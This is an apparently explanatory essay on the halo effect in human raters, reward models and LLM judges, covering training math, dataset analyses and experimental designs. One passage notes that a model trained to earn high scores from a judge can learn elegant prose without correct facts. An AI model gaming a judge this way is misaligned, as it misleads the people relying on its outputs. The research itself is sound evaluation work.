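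The single-criterion labels may also contain halo. Ito and Kashima treat them as unbiased in their analysis, but acknowledge that a worker could still rate one criterion based on a general impression of the text.

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, argue that human evaluators tend to confuse fluency with truth because of the halo effect. They recommend splitting a text into individual facts and checking each one. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used rating scales to measure factual correctness and completeness, and halo could easily affect such ratings.

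### How training would pass halo on

Suppose many raters label the level of trait B in text x. Rater r gives the label

Lᵣ(x) = B(x) + h[G(x) + gᵣ(x)] + eᵣ(x)

B(x) is the true level of the trait, and h is the strength of the halo, as before. G(x) is the part of the general impression that raters share, such as a liking for confident prose. The part specific to rater r is gᵣ(x), and eᵣ(x) is random noise, and both average zero across raters.

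A common way to train a judge is to minimise the squared difference between its score f(x) and the labels. For any text, the expected squared difference is

E[(Lᵣ − f)²] = Var(Lᵣ) + (E[Lᵣ] − f)²

The first term is the disagreement among raters, which the judge can't change. The second is smallest when the judge's score equals the average label. With enough data, and a model flexible enough to fit it, the judge therefore learns

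f(x) = B(x) + hG(x)

The private impressions and the noise cancel, but the shared halo stays at full strength. More raters or more texts would not remove it.

The correlation between one rater's labels is therefore a poor predictor of the correlation between a trained judge's scores. The table uses the earlier figures (a true correlation of .30 and a halo of .5) for two groups of raters.

| Raters | Correlation in one rater's labels | Correlation in the trained judge's scores |
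|---|---|---|
| Shared impression, noise variance of 1 | .44 | .66 |
| Private impressions, no noise | .44 | .30 |

Labels from the two groups of raters look the same, but a judge trained on one group's labels has a strong halo, while a judge trained on the other's has none. The first judge's scores for different qualities also correlate more strongly with each other than those of any rater it learned from, because training removed the noise that had been hiding the halo.

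A worker's impression of a text probably depends on both the text and the worker. Ito and Kashima proposed a statistical model in which the impression depends on the text's underlying quality, the worker's own leniency and random variation. A model trained on the ratings would learn only the part that depends on the text. At least one theory of reward models leaves that part out. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes that errors in overall preference labels correlate with errors in trait labels but average zero, so they would cancel with enough data.

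#### Noise in comparisons

Reward models often learn from comparisons between two answers. Random mistakes in the labels shrink the gap between the model's scores for the two answers but shouldn't reverse it, as long as most labels are right. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this by randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a preference dataset. Swapping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

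The mistakes didn't cancel completely, though. The correlation between reward and answer length rose from .16 with the original labels to .39 when the researchers swapped half of them. Labels swapped at that rate contain no information about which answer is better, so at least some of the model's tendency to give longer answers higher scores can't have come from people's judgments.

#### Halo from accurate labels

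A judge can acquire halo even from labels that contain none. Suppose every label is correct and the true correlation between grammar and argument quality is .30, but the judge can assess only grammar, which it does perfectly. If both traits are standardized, the judge's best prediction of an essay's argument label is .30 times its grammar score. The judge's scores for the two traits then correlate perfectly.

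This is the weak form of the halo effect, in which an impression fills in missing information. Unlike inherited halo, it would not be reduced by better labels, but a larger model that understands arguments might help.

### Trait ratings in HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback

HelpSteer2 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is a public set of human ratings that many developers use to train reward models. About 1,000 American annotators rated 21,362 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three people rating each answer. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer (2023), had one rating per answer. The table gives each trait's correlation with helpfulness.

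| Trait | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .853 | .943 |
| Coherence | .635 | .498 |
| Complexity | .236 | .181 |
| Verbosity | .256 | .060 |

Helpfulness and correctness ratings are almost perfectly correlated in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more for helpfulness now that nearly all answers are coherent. Averaging ratings from several annotators probably also raised the correlation by reducing noise. Much of the correlation must be real rather than a halo effect, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful.

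Some of the correlation between helpfulness and correctness may come from annotators making related errors on the two traits. Agreement between two annotators was about .79 for both traits. If we treat that figure as the reliability of one rating, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 3 × .79 / (1 + 2 × .79), or .92. If annotators' errors on the two traits were independent, the averages could then correlate at no more than about .92, even if the traits were identical. The observed correlation of .943 is slightly higher, so the errors probably weren't independent. This is a rough calculation, and halo is only one explanation. An annotator who overlooks a false statement will overrate the answer's correctness and, quite reasonably, its helpfulness too. In either case, errors that differ from annotator to annotator would mostly cancel in training.

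The low correlations with complexity and verbosity are weak evidence against halo. A high verbosity score is neither praise nor criticism, so an annotator who likes an answer has no obvious reason to raise or lower the score.

Annotators' explanations aren't much help in detecting halo either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) analyses the reasons annotators wrote for preferring one answer to another. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors, while 90.1% mentioned factors close to the official traits. But these reasons may leave out a halo effect, since the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment denied that liking the instructor had influenced their other ratings.

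Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict all five ratings by minimising squared error. Such a model should reproduce the close match between helpfulness and correctness ratings, whether it comes from halo or from a real connection between the two qualities. They argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model distinguish it from quality. This is plausible because verbosity ratings hardly correlate with helpfulness ratings, but the data contain few examples from which a model could learn to tell helpfulness from correctness.

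#### When the rater is GPT-4

Another popular dataset, *UltraFeedback* (2023), has ratings by GPT-4 instead of people. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) describes the ratings as scores from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, on answers from 17 language models. A judge that learns halo from these labels inherits it from another model. GPT-4's training included human feedback, so people may be the original source, but nobody can tell from the labels whether they are.

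With UltraFeedback's template for instruction-following, GPT-4 scores four answers at once on that trait alone. Scoring traits separately should prevent the score for one from influencing the score for another, but in Hu and colleagues' experiment GPT-4 confused traits even when each had its own prompt.

### Attractive faces and exaggerated style

The closest thing to a direct test of inheritance comes from image generation. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four portraits. All four were presented as AI-made, but two in each set were photographs of real people. Participants tended to rank the photograph of the more attractive person higher even when told to rank by image quality, and the effect was stronger when they were told to rank by aesthetic preference.

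The researchers then edited 40 features of 100 faces, one feature at a time, and scored the results with five models trained on human preferences. For four of the models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other feature, at .49 to .68. Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest features for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Many of the preference models started from CLIP, so the difference suggests that the bias appeared when they were trained on human preferences.

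The fifth preference model, ImageReward, had a weaker correlation of .30, which disappeared when the captions described each image in detail. The instructions for its human raters covered image fidelity, matching the prompt and avoiding harm, with little emphasis on personal taste. This fits the experiment with people, in which instructions about quality also produced less bias.

However, the preference models differ in more than the instructions given to their raters. Raters who are asked to choose the image they prefer are not making a mistake when they choose an attractive portrait, so the four models with the strongest bias may have accurately learned the preferences people were asked to give. ImageReward is the best test of halo in the narrower sense, and it showed the weakest effect.

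*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models for text, trained on a collection of preference data that includes HelpSteer2. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. *RATE* (2024) found that simply comparing long answers with short ones greatly overstates the effect of length on reward models, so controlled rewrites matter.

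The exaggerated features had an average correlation of −.12 with people's choices and +.36 with the reward models' choices. The models' choices therefore favoured features that people, on average, slightly disliked, which would not happen if the models had only learned the raters' preferences.

The training data may explain this. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Answers with lists may also have had better content, in which case the annotators were right to choose them. But a reward model that can't assess content well would learn to rely on the list, and would then prefer an answer with a list even when it had no other advantage.

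Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias by adding examples in which a plain answer beat one with an exaggerated feature, then training the models further. The gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. So labels can affect what a reward model favours. But the experiment measured overall preferences, so it doesn't show whether a list made the models rate an answer as more accurate.

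### Sources other than human labels

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

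The researchers then trained their own reward models on the same human preferences with the same settings. The difference between Gemma and Llama shrank during training but took about 100,000 comparisons to mostly disappear. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs of answers, so a judge trained on it could keep many associations from its starting model.

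These were differences in values, not in halo, but associations between traits, such as good spelling and accuracy, could persist in the same way. The small base models in Huang and colleagues' study had not been trained to follow instructions, but their scores for different kinds of damage still depended on something the traits had in common. This is the best evidence that something like halo can occur without human preference labels. It doesn't rule out human influence, because base models learn from text that includes reviews, marked essays and people's opinions of one another.

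Famous names may affect LLM judges in this way. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), an LLM rated business models after reading that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed them. The famous backers changed the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to the model's stored knowledge of the two men. But an investor's support may be evidence about a business, so the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong.

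Vague traits and joint scoring could also explain the halo in LLM judges. When Sunkavalli had judges score each trait in a separate call, their residual halo roughly halved. Their training was the same in both conditions, so human labels alone cannot explain the difference. The judges may still have learned from people to keep their scores consistent, but this could only affect their scores when they could see the earlier ones.

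### Judges that disagree with people

LLM judges' ratings often don't closely resemble people's, though one might expect them to if the judges had learned their halo from people. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a study of feedback for students, people's ratings of two kinds of advice were more closely related to their ratings of other teaching qualities than the LLM's were. Liu likewise concluded that prestige generally had less effect on LLMs' legal decisions than on people's.

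Rao and Callison-Burch found that four judges (three LLMs and a decision model) agreed more with one another than with human labels on all seven sets of texts rated on graded scales. The table gives the average quadratic weighted kappa among the judges, between the judges and the human labels, and between one human rater and the others.

| Texts | Judge with judge | Judge with human label | Rater with other raters |
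|---|---|---|---|
| English learners' essays | .38 | .18 | .50 |
| Single chatbot turns | .57 | .39 | .36 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | .61 | .35 | .29 |
| HelpSteer2 answers | .66 | .31 | – |
| Answers to forum questions | .70 | .46 | .39 |
| Replies from Topical-Chat | .65 | .53 | .46 |
| Replies from PersonaChat | .61 | .50 | .52 |

This pattern is consistent with inheritance, because judges that had inherited everything the raters share would also produce it. Suppose half the variance in human labels comes from what raters share, including any shared halo, and the other half is noise. Two judges that learned the shared part perfectly would correlate at 1 with each other, but only at √.5, or .71, with the labels. The last column suggests considerable noise, since on four of the six sets with several raters, the judges agreed with the labels more closely than one rater agreed with the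 rest.

Severity also affects kappa, which falls when one side is consistently stricter. The decision model and all three LLMs gave lower average scores than people did on six of the seven sets. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noise in the labels or a shared difference in severity could produce their result. Neither explanation has much to do with halo. Noise is a weaker explanation for the essay results, because the human raters agreed with one another far better than the judges agreed with them, but the judges were also very severe on the essays.

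High agreement between LLM judges isn't evidence that they inherited halo from human-labelled data. They may share errors because they learned from similar text or from each other's output. A test for inherited halo would have to check whether judges and people overrate the same texts on the same traits.

#### Verbosity and word count

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared ratings of 25 language models by 151 people and by three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). A model's average verbosity rating correlated with the length of its answers at .87 for the LLM judges and .44 for the people. The judges appear to have relied on length much more than the people did.

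Noise in the human ratings may explain much of the gap between the people's correlation of verbosity with length (.44) and the LLM judges' (.87). The LLMs rated all 2,500 answers, while the people rated a sample of 300, and the reliability of the people's average verbosity ratings was only .31. Random error of that size would limit their correlation with anything else to about √.31, or .56. Correcting for this error by dividing .44 by .56 gives .79, not far from the judges' figure. The correction is uncertain with only 25 models, but people's underlying idea of verbosity could be nearly as closely related to length as the judges' is.

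Relying on length would be halo if it raised ratings of an unrelated trait, such as accuracy, but it isn't halo when the trait being rated is verbosity. Even if judges and people really do differ, judges could still have inherited halo from human labels, because training can exaggerate the biases it passes on, as the reward models' bias toward lists suggests.

Whether LLM judges show more or less halo than people doesn't establish whether they inherited it from human-labelled data. A judge may have inherited a weaker version of its raters' halo and so show less than they do, or show more because it added its own. Sunkavalli also found that which group shows more residual halo can change with the choice of raters and rubrics.

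### Training one model on two sets of labels

A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same texts, with labels that differ only in their halo. Researchers could set the level of each trait when they build the texts, as they did when they damaged one aspect of an essay at a time. One copy would learn from the correct trait scores, and the other from the same scores plus half of each text's general impression, which gives a halo of .5. Both copies would then score new texts in which the grammar had changed but the argument had not.

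Suppose the damage lowers the general impression by one point. If the argument score falls by 0.2 points in the first copy and by 0.7 in the second, the labels caused 0.5 points of the second copy's halo, and the base model or the scoring method caused the other 0.2. If the score falls by 0.4 in both, the halo did not come from the labels. A third copy, trained on correct scores with random noise added, would show whether random errors in the labels have the same effect.

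No study seems to have trained the same base model on trait ratings of text with different amounts of halo. Christian and colleagues kept the labels the same and changed the base model. *Aligning to Illusions* kept the base model the same and swapped labels, but this added random errors, not halo. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer by changing what the data taught about particular features, but they measured overall preferences rather than trait ratings.

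Artificial halo might be easier to learn than the halo in human ratings, so a second version should use labels from people. It could use Ito and Kashima's two conditions, in which some workers rate one criterion at a time and others rate all five together, on the same texts. Their 86 texts are too few to train a judge well, but the method isn't expensive. Ito and Kashima paid 2 cents for a single rating and 5 cents for a set of five. At those rates, three workers per text for 10,000 short texts would cost $3,000 with separate ratings and $1,500 with joint ones. The separate labels would still contain some halo, so this version would probably underestimate how much halo a judge can inherit.

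Before training a judge on human labels, developers could run a simpler test by putting the labels in the prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge was given four examples with verdicts before assessing new texts. Its acceptance rate rose to 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus when most of the verdicts were acceptances, but stayed close to the consensus when most were rejections. The experiment concerned leniency, not halo, but the asymmetry suggests testing favourable and unfavourable impressions separately, since a judge might learn to overrate the arguments in well-written essays without learning to underrate those in badly written ones.

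## Whether halo makes ratings less accurate or less useful

Removing halo from an LLM judge's scores is worthwhile only if the halo makes them worse, whatever its source. Psychologists disagreed about whether halo harmed human ratings. Most long assumed that it did, but by the 1980s a few studies had found that ratings with more halo were sometimes more accurate.

### Halo as a measure of rating quality

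Lance and colleagues' experiments, a year after *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, still supported the older view that a general impression inflates the correlations between traits, so that view has held up better than the paper suggests. The view that halo is simply the rater's error looks weaker, because Murphy and Anhalt found that a rater's halo changes with the people and behaviour being rated.

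In *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, Balzer and Sulsky (1992) criticised the use of halo to judge the quality of ratings. They argued that researchers had no agreed definition of halo and that the definitions they used didn't correspond systematically to the measures. The measures were only weakly related to one another and were unrelated to the validity or accuracy of the ratings.

*The halo effect: Is it a unitary concept?*, by Fox, Bizman and Herrmann, lists four common measures of halo. Two of them are the correlation between traits and dispersion, which is how much one person's scores vary from trait to trait. These two measures can give opposite results. Suppose a teacher gives three essays 5, 4 and 3 for grammar and 3, 2 and 1 for argument. The scores correlate perfectly, which suggests extreme halo, but every essay has a two-point gap between its traits, which suggests very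 little. A second teacher gives four essays 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, and 4 and 4 for the same traits. These scores don't correlate at all, which suggests no halo, but the average gap is only half a point, which suggests more halo than the first teacher showed.

*Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-Based Performance Evaluations* (Tallarigo, 1988) cites a proof that the two measures are equivalent if researchers first standardise the scores for each trait. Standardising removes the first teacher's two-point gap, which arose only because the teacher marked argument harder than grammar.

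The two standards disagree more seriously in Tallarigo's own data. In the experiment, 293 people, nearly all psychology students, rated videotaped lectures on eight traits, such as preparation and grasp of the material. Their ratings of different traits were highly correlated, so by the traditional standard they had failed to tell the traits apart. But the true correlations, which came from expert ratings, averaged about .95, and 88% of the raters had lower correlations than the true ones, so by that standard they had separated the traits too much.

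Balzer and Sulsky concluded that halo may be more useful for studying how raters think than for evaluating their ratings. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* similarly proposed a moratorium only on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research. Both objections are to the measures, and a general impression that none of them detects can still make a rater badly wrong.

### When more halo goes with more accuracy

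The weak link between rater errors and accuracy (an average correlation of .05) held across different kinds of accuracy. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* used four measures devised by the psychologist Lee Cronbach. Elevation is whether the rater's overall average is right. Differential elevation is whether the rater places people correctly relative to one another overall. Stereotype accuracy is whether the rater knows which traits are strong or weak in the group as a whole. Differential accuracy is whether the rater correctly identifies each person's own strengths and weaknesses. The analysis found no conditions that changed the link. Even at the 90th percentile, the corrected correlations averaged only .11.

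Some studies found that halo and accuracy rose together. In Murphy and Balzer's *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations* (1986), raters who waited a day gave ratings that were more highly correlated and more accurate than those of raters who rated immediately. Murphy and Balzer suggested that the raters who waited had forgotten details and relied on their general impressions, which may have preserved more of the valid information. The idea that halo can be legitimate is older, as the title of Bingham's *Halo, Invalid and Valid* (1939) suggests.

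#### How an impression can help

A general impression is most useful when the rater has little direct evidence about a trait. Suppose a supervisor's impression of employees correlates at .81 with their true initiative, as in the earlier worked example. The supervisor has also seen some behaviour that shows initiative directly, but this evidence is noisy. The best estimate gives the direct evidence a weight of

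w = .35 / (.35 + v)

and gives the remaining weight to the level of initiative that the impression predicts. Here .35 is the share of the variance in initiative that the impression leaves unexplained, and v is the variance of the noise in the direct evidence. The last three columns of the table give the correlation between the supervisor's estimate and the employees' true initiative.

| Direct evidence | Noise variance | Best weight on it | Evidence alone | Impression alone | Both |
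|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 4 | .08 | .45 | .81 | .82 |
| Plentiful | .1 | .78 | .95 | .81 | .96 |

A supervisor with thin evidence who refused to use the impression would be much less accurate. With plentiful evidence, the impression hardly matters.

But if the supervisor estimates job knowledge in the same way from equally thin evidence, the two sets of ratings will correlate at about .96, even though the true correlation is .30. The supervisor will rank employees fairly well on both traits but will barely be able to tell which trait a particular employee is weaker in. The calculation also assumes the impression is informative. If it comes from sharing a hobby with the employee, using it only adds error.

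#### Why the studies disagree

Delaying ratings doesn't reliably improve them. Tallarigo used lecture tapes from Murphy and Balzer's research and had raters wait zero, one, two or seven days before rating the lecturers. Waiting one day made no significant difference to accuracy. After two days, raters were worse at placing the lecturers relative to one another, and the correlations between their ratings were further from the true ones.

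Higher observed correlations still went with greater accuracy on three of Cronbach's four measures. This is less surprising when the true correlations average .95. A lecturer who is good at one thing is then good at nearly everything, so a rater who gives similar scores throughout is close to right. The raters with lower correlations may just have given noisier ratings. Each rater also saw only four lectures, so each rater's correlations are very rough estimates.

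The exception was differential elevation, which was worse when the observed correlations were higher. One likely reason is that a mistaken impression of a lecturer moves all eight scores in the same direction, so the errors don't partly cancel in the lecturer's average as independent errors would.

Palmer, Feldman and Thomas (2009), in *Examination and Measurement of Halo Via Curvilinear Regression*, found evidence of a curved relationship between halo and accuracy, which another researcher had proposed in 1988. Ratings can be inaccurate when the correlations between traits are too low as well as when they are too high. If a study includes raters both above and below the most accurate level of halo, a straight line through the data will be nearly flat, which could help explain the average of .05. If nearly all the raters are below that level, as in Tallarigo's study, accuracy will be higher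 where observed halo is higher.

Even with the curve, halo is not a good measure of accuracy, because finding the best point requires knowing the true correlations. Ratings can also have exactly the right correlation and still be wrong, as when the rater in the earlier example tossed a coin to decide which trait to raise.

### Ratings as a check on selection tests

Employers often use performance ratings to validate a selection test, by checking whether people who scored well on the test later get good ratings. If halo contaminates the ratings, removing it should improve this check. In 1980 Frank Landy and colleagues proposed removing halo by subtracting from each trait rating the part that an overall rating could predict.

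*Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* objects that this adjustment treats every correlation between a trait and overall performance as error, so it also removes real differences between employees. As an extreme case, suppose a supervisor with no halo and no noise rates only initiative and job knowledge, which truly correlate at .30, and the overall rating is their rescaled sum. Subtracting what the overall rating predicts from each trait rating leaves half the difference between the two traits for initiative and the negative of that for job knowledge, so the adjusted ratings correlate at −1. With five traits that all correlate at .30, the adjusted ratings would correlate at −.25.

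Barry Nathan and Nancy Tippins tested Landy's proposal in a working paper listed in the Center for Effective Organizations' *Research and Insights Archive*. The question in its title is whether the method gives "purer" or "poorer" criteria. Their 1990 article reports a field study of whether test validation results depend on halo.

In principle, halo may or may not make ratings less accurate or less useful. Suppose a test correlates at .30 with the true levels of both initiative and job knowledge. In the extreme case, ratings adjusted to remove halo contain only the difference between the two traits, so the test will not correlate with them at all. An employer who trusted the adjusted ratings would discard a useful test.

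Halo can raise the correlation between a test and a rating. If the ratings of initiative have a noise variance of 1 and no halo, the test correlates with them at .21. Adding a halo of .5 from an accurate overall impression raises this to .28, because the rating now also reflects job knowledge, which the test predicts too. If the halo instead comes from the rater liking the employee for reasons unrelated to work, the correlation falls slightly, to .20. A rating can therefore correlate more strongly with the test while being less specific to initiative.

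*Appraisal Ratings, Halo, and Selection* reports a field study of shop staff. The researchers wrote a questionnaire with three scales, one for dealing with people, one for emotions and energy, and one for solitary style. None of the three correlated with the ratings supervisors gave about eight weeks later, but an overall scale made from all three did. The researchers concluded that supervisors mostly rate their global impression of a person, and that these impressions are useful measures of overall performance.

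The second conclusion is better supported than the first. If three unrelated scales each correlate with a rating at .12, their sum correlates with it at .12 × √3, or .21. In a study of moderate size, the three small correlations could easily fall short of significance while the larger one reached it, even if the supervisors' ratings had no halo. The study does support the idea that ratings high in halo can still contain information about overall performance.

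### When an LLM judge gives one total

Many people who use LLM judges only want to know which answer or essay is better overall. They may add up the trait scores or look only at the total. In that case, an accurate general impression that influences the separate scores does little harm and may reduce the effect of noise.

An inaccurate impression harms a total more than its effect on a single trait score suggests, because averaging reduces independent noise but not an error that all the scores share. Suppose a judge scores five traits, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1, and a liking for elegant prose adds the same amount to all five scores, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a single trait score, the noise is twice as large as the halo. In the average of the five, the noise shrinks to 1/√5, or about 0.45, but the halo is still 0.5. Averaging more traits would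 not reduce the halo.

Whether the impression is accurate can also depend on how the ratings are used. In ordinary essays, good prose may be a fair clue to good content. But when a model is trained to earn a high score from the judge, it can learn to write elegantly without getting its facts right, and its prose is then no longer a reliable clue to its content.

### When an LLM judge gives a profile

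A student who wants to know what to practise needs a profile of strengths and weaknesses. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) examined whether LLM judges can provide one, using 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. In an earlier project, 80 trained raters had scored every essay overall and on ten aspects, including complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate.

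The 80 raters agreed poorly, so Bannò and colleagues kept only the 12 whose scores fitted a Rasch model acceptably on every aspect and overall. They used each essay's average score, adjusted for rater severity, as the reference. GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B scored the same essays, with separate prompts for each aspect and for the overall score.

The table gives rank correlations with the human reference for three aspects. "Own" means the correlation uses the judge's or rater's score for that aspect, and "overall" means it uses the overall score instead. To simulate normal marking, the human row uses the scores of one of the 12 raters, picked at random for each essay.

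| Scores from | Complexity, own | Complexity, overall | Logicality, own | Logicality, overall | Willingness, own | Willingness, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .848 | .927 | .810 | .921 | .340 | .910 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .753 | .738 | .769 | .764 | .457 | .754 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .814 | .758 | .824 | .771 | .554 | .724 |
| One human rater | .737 | .763 | .723 | .762 | .696 | .750 |

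GPT-4.1's overall score tracked the reference for complexity better than its complexity score did. For the human raters, the overall score tracked the reference better than the aspect's own score on all three aspects. For Qwen and Llama, this was true only for willingness.

These results are possible because the reference scores hardly distinguish the aspects. The reference scores for overall quality correlated at .993 with those for complexity and at .976 with those for willingness, so a judge can do very well on every aspect by measuring only general quality. Some of this overlap is probably real, but the raters had to give their overall score first, which could have encouraged halo. Averaging the scores of 12 raters would not remove the effect of an impression that they shared.

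#### Comparing an essay with itself

Bannò and colleagues designed a second test that general quality alone cannot pass. They standardised the reference scores for each aspect, so that 0 is the average essay and 1 is one standard deviation above it. For each essay they then subtracted the score for an aspect from the essay's average over all ten:

Δᵢ = μ − zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the standardised score for aspect i and μ is the essay's average. An aspect is a weakness if its Δ is at least one standard deviation above zero, using the standard deviation of the Δs for that aspect, and a strength if its Δ is at least that far below zero. Suppose an essay has an average of 1.0 but scores 0.5 for accuracy, and the Δs for accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.3. The essay's Δ for accuracy is 0.5, which is more than 0.3, so accuracy is a weakness even though the essay is more accurate than most.

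The researchers calculated the same differences from each judge's scores and measured how well those differences identified the human-defined weaknesses and strengths. They used F₀.₅, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when the judge flags the right essays. It penalises false alarms more than omissions because false feedback could mislead a student.

| Scores from | Weaknesses, all aspects | Strengths, all aspects | Strengths in complexity | Weaknesses in willingness |
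|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 74.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 | 65.2 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 | 70.0 | 20.1 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.8 |

Bannò and colleagues conclude that LLMs tend to be better than a single human rater at finding weaknesses and worse at finding strengths. On average, this held only for GPT-4.1. Qwen and Llama were slightly worse than the human rater at finding weaknesses, and Llama was slightly better at finding strengths. Results for single aspects varied much more than these averages.

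All the scores are also less impressive than they look. Flagging every essay gives an F₀.₅ of 12.2, which the researchers treat as the level of chance. But they report each judge at its best threshold, and one possible threshold flags everything, so even random scores would usually do a little better than 12.2. Qwen's 12.7 for weaknesses in willingness is probably no better than guessing. The human raters have a different advantage, because each was one of the 12 whose scores made up the reference.

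All three LLMs were far better than the human rater at spotting essays whose complexity was a relative strength. GPT-4.1's complexity score was worse than its overall score at ranking the essays, but it contained information about complexity that the overall score could not. Someone who looked only at the rank correlations might have replaced the complexity score with the overall score. Doing this for every aspect would have made each student's scores identical across aspects.

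A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a score is usefully independent, though. GPT-4.1's willingness score had a correlation of only .340 with the reference, and it was also poor at finding weaknesses in willingness.

The within-essay test checks the profile, and it can miss halo. If a good impression adds half a point to all ten scores, subtracting the essay's average removes the half point, and the profile is as accurate as before. Halo makes the profile less accurate when the judge replaces its assessment of each trait with the impression, because the real differences between traits then shrink in the scores until noise hides them. A judge with strong halo by the formula might therefore still give students good advice about what to practise.

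### Whether traits move together across fine-tuned models

Halo can also create a false finding about the models under study. Suppose researchers fine-tune one language model in thirty ways to learn whether training that makes a model sound more confident also makes it more accurate. An LLM judge scores each version's answers for confidence (trait A) and accuracy (trait B).

Confidence varies across the versions with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge measures it perfectly. Accuracy is the same in every version. But the judge is swayed by a confident tone, so it adds .3 × A to the accuracy score, along with random noise that has a standard deviation of .2. The two scores then correlate at

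r = .3 / √(.3² + .2²) = .83

The researchers would probably report that confidence and accuracy are correlated. With thirty versions, a correlation this high would easily be statistically significant, even though accuracy never changed.

More careful measurement makes the false result look stronger. If the researchers average four accuracy scores for each version, the noise falls to .1 and the correlation rises to .95. With 25 scores, the correlation reaches .99. One extra point of confidence still raises the accuracy score by only .3 points on average. Researchers should report this slope as well as the correlation, because the correlation doesn't show how small the change is.

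Adding more fine-tuned versions would not expose the error either. Nor would separate scoring, or a second judge that is equally impressed by confidence.

The simplest way to expose the error is to ask factual questions with known answers and have a program, rather than the judge, count the correct responses. The count would be about the same for every version, while the judge's accuracy scores rose with confidence.

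If no answer key exists, the researchers can rewrite one version's answers in a more confident or more cautious tone and have people check that the facts stay the same. In this example, the accuracy score would rise by .30 for each point of added confidence. The researchers could then compare this with the slope across the fine-tuned versions. If that slope were .45, about .15 of it might be a real change in accuracy. If it were .30, the effect of tone would account for all of it.

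A third design removes the tone before the judge scores accuracy. Another model could extract the factual claims from each answer and give the judge only a plain list of them. This works if the extraction keeps the errors and drops the confident wording, so the researchers would need to check a sample by hand.

The researchers should also train some versions on false facts without changing how confident they sound. If the judge's accuracy score doesn't fall for these versions, an unchanged score for the others means little, because the judge may be unable to detect changes in accuracy.
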